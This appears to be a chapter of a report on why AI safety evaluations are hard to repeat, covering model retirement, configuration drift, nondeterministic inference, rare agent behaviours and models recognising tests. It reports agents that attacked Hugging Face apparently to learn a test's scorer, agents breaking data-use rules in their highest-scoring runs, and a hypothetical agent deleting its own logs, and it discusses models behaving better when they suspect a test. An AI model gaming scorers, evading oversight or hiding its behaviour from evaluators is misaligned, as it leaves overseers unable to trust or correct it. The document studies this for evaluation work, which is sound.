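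The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was done for a good security reason, but it limited what the inquiry could establish. Investigators can learn from transcripts that an agent joined the attack after receiving an impossible task, but someone has to run the model again with a possible task to find out whether it would have attacked anyway.

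The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. The researchers found several errors in the analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled them. They would have had more reason to trust the analysis if a different company's model had done it.

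OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and it limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The researchers said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might deter companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

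This access was enough to establish much of what the agents had done, but not how the model would behave next time. A second team could still check what the agents had done, because transcripts, unlike secret questions, can be used more than once. That would require OpenAI to keep the transcripts and give the team access to them.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have reason to worry about security. METR (2026) describes how someone stole one of its researchers' API keys and used a partner company's model heavily before METR noticed. METR revoked the researcher's access, tightened its rules on where staff may keep credentials, and had a security firm confirm that the thief had taken nothing else. The thief gained only the use of a model, but a similar lapse could be far more serious if an evaluator held the weights.

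Even slightly deeper access can also reveal trade secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a closed model's architecture from its token probabilities. AI companies fear that embedded staff could take what they learn to a rival, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. Evaluators could also misuse a version of the model without safeguards, or leak the methods they used to get past a filter.

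Evaluators reply that they can manage these risks. METR, for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Charnock and Casper point out that a developer can provide activations through an API without releasing the weights. They also recommend methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire and supervised reading rooms.

Agreeing on what counts as a trade secret is harder, because the same fact can be both commercially valuable and important for judging risk. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publications as late as October 5. Anthropic now says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI now says it doesn't seek approval over the full text and only redacts confidential information.

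Two of the safeguards under discussion would make repeat testing harder. One would have company employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and so see the test questions. The other would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which protects trade secrets but leaves fewer qualified people to carry out a second test.

### Depth or independence

In an auditing experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, but a team with only API access did not. Apollo Research argues that deeper access will matter more as models get better at recognising tests, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it noticed one. An evaluator who can read and alter the model's activations can check for this without relying on what the model writes.

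An embedded evaluator gets deeper access but depends on the company, which chooses who comes in, agrees the scope and can decline to renew the arrangement. Independent outsiders can test a model without an invitation, but only with the access a customer has.

Outsiders with secret questions can test claims about what the public product does, and they don't lose access if the result is harsh. Embedded evaluators can test claims about training, monitoring and unreleased models. The Forum's signatories want embedded evaluation to add to outside research rather than replace it.

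Embedded evaluators could also help outsiders learn whether used test questions are fit to use again. OpenAI says its assessors can see training data where their work requires it. An outsider could give an embedded evaluator hashes of short passages from a secret test, and the evaluator could compare them with hashes of passages in the next model's training data. A match would show that those questions had leaked. If there were no match, the outsider could put the chance of a leak well below the one in ten assumed earlier, and the old questions would regain much of their value. However, the search would miss paraphrases, and the developer would have to supply the complete training data.

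## Whether a model can be preserved for a second test

Evaluators would need far fewer secret questions if someone kept a copy of the model that the first evaluator tested. Unchanged weights cannot learn from leaked questions, so a second evaluator could put the old questions to the copy. The argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them exactly.
2. The copy behaves as the original did.
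3. A second evaluator can therefore repeat the first test on the copy.

A model's weights are numbers in a file, so they can be copied exactly, and comparing hashes shows whether a copy matches the original. Testing also leaves the file intact, whereas testing a bloodstain uses some of it up. But a copy of the weights won't always behave as the original did, because the weights are only one part of the system that the first evaluator tested. Even a complete copy of that system can give two different replies to the same question.

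### Retired models

A second evaluator also has to be able to run the copy. Anyone can keep the files of an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model decides how long outsiders can use it, sometimes for only a few weeks. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) checks its own earlier results from tests run between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models were no longer available, so nobody could repeat the study as designed.

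Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide which startups to fund, using identical pitches from founders who differed only in gender, origin and university. A year after the first round, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the service that the audit used. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

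Providers promised zero to six months' notice of such changes and missed their deadlines in both cases that Facchini could check. New York City, by contrast, lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

A developer can retire a model without destroying its weights. But a promise to keep them would be of little use to a second evaluator unless the developer also promised to run the model again. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI encrypted the main model involved, and the investigators could not query it. To be useful, the promise would need to cover how long the developer will keep the weights, who may ask for a new test, and which configuration the developer will restore.

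### What to store besides the weights

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding (the prompt, memory, tools and other software around the model), and C is the context, such as who uses the system and for what. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals use identical weights. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other has the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it answers. The second system may refuse to give advice that the first gives at once, and nobody could predict this difference from the weights alone.

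An evaluator who wants to repeat a test therefore needs to store everything that could affect the replies:

| Part of the system | What to store |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The full text, including parts that the product fills in automatically |
| Tools | The software, its version and what the model may do with it |
| Filters | The classifiers and the thresholds at which they block a request |
| Routing | The rules that send a request to one model or another |
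| Sampling and reasoning | Temperature, random seed and how long the model may reason |
| Serving | Software version, numerical precision and type of chip |
| Memory and documents | Notes about the user and any database the model searches |
| Outside sites | The pages an agent visited and the replies it received |

If one of these is missing, the evaluator can't simply correct the score for it. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three leading models with four kinds of scaffolding, including a prompt that told the model to help users check its answers. That prompt raised one model's score for such help to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's, so a correction that worked for one model could be wrong for a different one.

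Outside websites are the hardest part to store. Suppose the evaluator saved all 40 web pages that an agent visited during the first test. In the second test, the agent may search for something else and need a page that nobody saved. The evaluator can let the agent use the live web, which has changed since the first test, or return an error message that the agent would not have received the first time. Storing a whole closed environment, such as a simulated company network, avoids this problem, but the test covers only what the agent does in that environment.

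### Changes under the same name

Developers and cloud companies change these parts often, and outsiders may not notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the result "configuration drift" and warns that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, even if the weights stay the same. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold and withdraw the findings automatically when those conditions change.

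Some changes are accidents. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the software and servers that ran its Claude models. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. If the evaluator in the opening example had sent 1,200 questions in that hour, the wrong servers would have answered about 190 of them on average. On Google's cloud service, the same bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. Two evaluators could have tested the same model in the same week and got different results because they reached it through different companies.

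Another bug sometimes produced completely wrong calculations, but only when the server was processing certain numbers of requests together. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and *Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't name the providers that switch to weaker models when overloaded. An evaluator who sees only the replies would have trouble telling a deliberate switch from a bug.

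Other changes are deliberate and affect only one product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the company's coding product. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep replies short. The instruction lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. None of these changes affected the API, so an evaluator who tested the models there would have found nothing wrong.

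Anthropic's staff also could not at first reproduce the problems that users had correctly reported. Two unrelated internal experiments made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and finding it took more than a week.

A dated snapshot name should at least guarantee the same weights, but outsiders have few ways to check this. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied a "fingerprint" that OpenAI attaches to some replies to identify the configuration that produced them. Over two months they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. The four names that were dated snapshots each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. No fingerprint accounted for more than 19% of any model's replies.

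Changes in the fingerprint don't show that the snapshots behaved differently from one day to the next, because OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the fingerprint covers, and it may change when a request reaches a different but equivalent server. But an evaluator can't use it to confirm that a configuration is unchanged. OpenAI has also deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "bound" if later testers can still use the name attached to it to reach the configuration that the first evaluator tested. If a claim is not bound, a replication could fail for at least three reasons: the first result was wrong, the two evaluators used different methods, or the system has changed.

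### Checking which model an API serves

An outsider can sometimes tell from the replies whether an API is serving the model it advertises. A dishonest provider could save money by sending, say, one request in ten to a cheaper model. This is hard to detect because honest providers also differ, for example in temperature or system prompt, and the tester has to disregard those differences.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The evaluator needs the weights of the advertised model and runs that model on its own hardware to score each reply:

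z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / sqrt(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t is how surprising token t of the reply is to the advertised model, measured as minus the logarithm of its probability. H_t is how surprising the model's own choice would be on average at that point, and σ_t² is the variance of that surprise. If the advertised model wrote the reply, z should usually be near 0 and rarely above 3. The test has three steps:

1. The evaluator sends 200 prompts and scores the replies.
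2. It recalculates the scores at many temperatures and picks the one that brings their total closest to zero. This removes differences that affect all the replies, such as a provider's choice of temperature.
3. It counts the replies that still score above 3. If there are more than honest set-ups of the model would produce, it reports a substitution.

The researchers tried this on 26 apparently honest services offering two open-weight models, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. They then simulated providers that replaced 10% of replies with another model's. In 13 of 16 cases, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. One test cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

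Two older methods did much worse. Once the researchers allowed for the same range of honest differences, neither detected a 10% substitution on short replies. One of the two, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), was designed to catch substitutes such as a quantised copy of the advertised model.

In one case, API-TAIL caught almost none of the 10% substitutions, even with 400 prompts. The substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary settings. A pass is therefore not reliable evidence against a quiet switch to an older version.

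A pass also provides little evidence about the configuration, because the test is designed not to detect changes to the system prompt and sampling settings. Those changes can greatly affect safety, so an evaluator repeating a test would need to check the weights and the configuration separately.

Outsiders can't use this method on a closed model, since they don't have its weights. But they can save replies from the first test and later compare them with new replies to the same prompts. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends "statistical model signatures" of this kind for the second of its four assurance levels. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a developer who recognises the prompts could adjust a new configuration to answer them as the old one did. Attestation, where the model runs in an enclave, gives stronger proof because it identifies the software directly.

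### Different replies from the same system

The model can still reply differently when the evaluator has stored everything and the weights and configuration match exactly, because most products select each word partly at random. Replies vary even at temperature zero, when the model always outputs the most probable word.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why a model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

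A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which can change how the result is rounded. The reply an evaluator gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ too.

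Researchers asked an open-weight model from the Qwen family to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

They then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This made the model slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

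An evaluator who holds the weights can repeat a run word for word, as long as the chips and software versions also stay the same. This helps check whether the first evaluator reported the replies honestly. But 1,000 identical replies provide no more information about the model than one does. To find out how often a model gives dangerous advice, the evaluator has to let the replies vary and count the dangerous ones.

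Small changes in wording can matter as well. The instruction that lowered Claude Code's scores was only two sentences long. A second evaluator should first use the exact wording of the first test, then try paraphrases. If a fault appears only with the original wording, the first report was right, but the problem is narrower than readers may have assumed.

### Long agent runs

Agents vary more than chatbots because each step depends on the ones before it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs, in which agents attempted 500 programming tasks ten times in each of twelve set-ups. Within a set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not help. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then tried different solutions.

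The standard deviation between runs was around 1.5 points in many of the set-ups. With that much variation, if two evaluators each ran the 500 tasks once, their scores would have to differ by about 4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Results on individual tasks are much less predictable than the average score. One agent solved 34% of the tasks on a typical attempt. Over five attempts, it would solve 53% at least once but only 16% every time. It would therefore get mixed results on about 37% of the tasks, and a second evaluator who repeated one of those once could easily get the opposite result. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expenses task and 0.10 on another.

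*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found much less variation. It ran two agents through the whole test three times, and the standard deviations were only 1.2 and 0.7 points, with no change in ranking. The large swings in SaaS-Bench are compatible with this because good and bad luck on separate tasks partly cancel out in an average. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) also notes that averages can hide instability in individual cases. An evaluator can often reproduce an average score with a few runs, but needs many more to check a report of a particular incident.

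Scores also vary when an AI judge marks the same transcripts more than once. *MM-ToolSandBox* reports standard deviations of 0.8 to 1 point across three markings of the same stored transcripts. An evaluator who uses an AI judge should therefore store the judge along with the model.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had six pairings of agent software and model each try 52 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Results from identical runs of one pairing typically varied more than the averages of the six pairings did. Comparing two pairings on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking different agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The researchers used hosted models and could not record which build served each run, so changes by the provider may explain some of the variation.

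In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the rules about which data it could use, and those runs included the seven highest scores. If violations were equally common in every pairing, an evaluator who made 20 runs would have about a 52% chance of seeing none.

### A behaviour that appears once in 1,000 runs

Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers are rarer than that. Suppose an agent deletes its own logs in one run out of 1,000, and the first evaluator happens to see it. A second evaluator tests the same snapshot in the same configuration. If the true rate is p, the chance of never seeing the behaviour in n independent runs is

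(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of never seeing the behaviour is about 37%. So more than a third of careful evaluators who made 1,000 runs would report that they could not reproduce a correct finding. The second evaluator would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

The table shows how much a failure to reproduce the behaviour should lower the confidence of a reader who was 90% sure of the first report, assuming that the behaviour never happens if the report was wrong.

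| Runs without seeing the behaviour | Chance of this if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Confidence in the first report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 74% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 77% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 31% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 6% |

A thousand clean runs are weak evidence against the first report, but 5,000 are strong evidence that it was wrong or that the behaviour is much rarer than reported. The second possibility is serious because a single sighting in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000. If the second evaluator sees nothing in another 1,000 runs, neither evaluator has made a mistake, and the best estimate becomes 1 in 2,000.

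A rare behaviour can still do a lot of damage in a popular product. If it occurs in 1 of every 40,000 runs, a product with a million runs a day would produce about 25 cases a day.

Thousands of agent runs are also expensive. The runs by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged about 426,000 tokens each, so 3,000 runs of that length would use about 1.3 billion tokens.

Saved transcripts can greatly reduce the number of runs the second evaluator needs. Suppose the agent deletes its logs only after it finds an administrator's password. It finds the password in 1 run out of 100 and then deletes the logs 1 time in 10, which gives the overall rate of 1 in 1,000. If the first evaluator saved the transcript and the state of the computer at the moment the agent found the password, the second evaluator can start new runs from there. About 29 runs would then give a 95% chance of seeing the deletion. The evaluator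 could not learn from these runs how often agents find the password, but could estimate that separately with a few hundred ordinary runs.

A second test that starts from a saved point needs the original model and configuration. If the developer has changed either, a test that finds no problem may mean only that the new system behaves differently.

### When the model recognises the test

Even a perfect copy of a model can mislead two evaluators in the same way, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with ordinary users. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did so to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, which suggests that some models already take the test into account.

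Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 80% of an evaluator's runs, the evaluator will measure a failure rate of about 0.2%, and so will a second evaluator who repeats the test on a frozen copy. Their results agree, but the rate for users is 1%, five times as high, if the model never mistakes ordinary use for a test.

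If the second evaluator writes more realistic prompts, and the model recognises only 30% of them, the measured rate rises to 0.7%. Both evaluators measured correctly and the weights are identical, but readers might conclude that one evaluator made a mistake or that the developer changed the model.

The model may also recognise the second test more easily if it can look up a published description of the first or has saved notes about it. The evaluator can test offline and clear the model's memory, but a model that usually has web access may take the lack of access as another sign of a test.

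*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes measuring how differently a model behaves in tests and in conditions closer to ordinary use. Evaluators would measure each behaviour separately, since a model could hide its skill at hacking and still give everyone the same medical advice. They would also remove possible clues that it is a test, see whether the behaviour changes, and limit the published claim to what the evidence supports.

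Some findings hold even if the model recognises every test. If an agent deleted its logs during a test, it did so regardless of what it believed about its situation. If evaluators have established that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the failure rate they measure is a lower limit on the rate in ordinary use. But good behaviour during a test doesn't establish that the model is safe, because it may have been a response to the test.

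A preserved snapshot lets the evaluator change one clue at a time, such as an obviously invented company name, while keeping the weights and everything else fixed. On an API that may change from week to week, any difference in the model's behavior could also come from an update.

### Signed records and new samples

For a second test, an evaluator can preserve the means to draw new samples of the model's behaviour and a record of the samples that the first evaluator drew. A stored model can answer any number of questions, whereas a frozen blood sample can run out. But the model's answers can depend on how a question is worded and whether the model detects that it is being tested, while the alcohol content of blood doesn't vary in this way. A second evaluator may fail to see a rare behaviour that the first one saw without either being wrong, whereas if a second laboratory finds no alcohol in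 blood that first tested positive, one of the two laboratories has probably made a mistake.

Drawing new samples requires the weights, the stored configuration, and someone able and willing to run them. Before a retest, the evaluator can check the stored system by repeating some public prompts from the first test. The replies need not match word for word, but a difference in scores too large to be chance would suggest that the system had changed.

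Records matter most when the model is no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* recommends treating the raw output of every run as the main product of a study and presenting any ranking as true only for its date. The original study had reported that certain families of models failed, but the paper's own logs could not show whether the cause was the model, the provider, the testing software or a time limit that cut off long reasoning. The models have since been retired, so nobody can find out. Evaluators should therefore keep error messages and failed runs as well as successful ones.

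*The Evaluation Differential* adds the date of access, the number of queries allowed and any cases that the evaluator left out. An evaluator can easily improve a result by leaving out awkward cases, and a later reader can't tell unless the record lists them.

If the evaluator digitally signs the record and publishes its hash on the day of the test, anyone given the record can check that nobody has altered it since, but the evaluator could still have invented the replies before signing. To rule that out, the developer could sign each reply as it leaves the server, or the model could run in an enclave that signs the replies. Transcripts contain the test questions, so the evaluator should give the transcripts to whoever holds the reserve and publish only the hash.

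With a trustworthy record, a second evaluator can mark the replies again, look for faults the first evaluator missed and confirm that a reported incident took place. To ask new questions or better estimate how often the incident happens, the evaluator needs the model itself.

If the model no longer exists, evaluators can still learn something from its successors. In Facchini's audit, every model in every round gave more money to founders from elite universities, including the models that had replaced retired ones, though the size of the preference changed. A second evaluator could use a newer model to test a claim about how language models of this kind tend to behave, but would have to rely on the first evaluator's records for the exact failure rate of a retired model.
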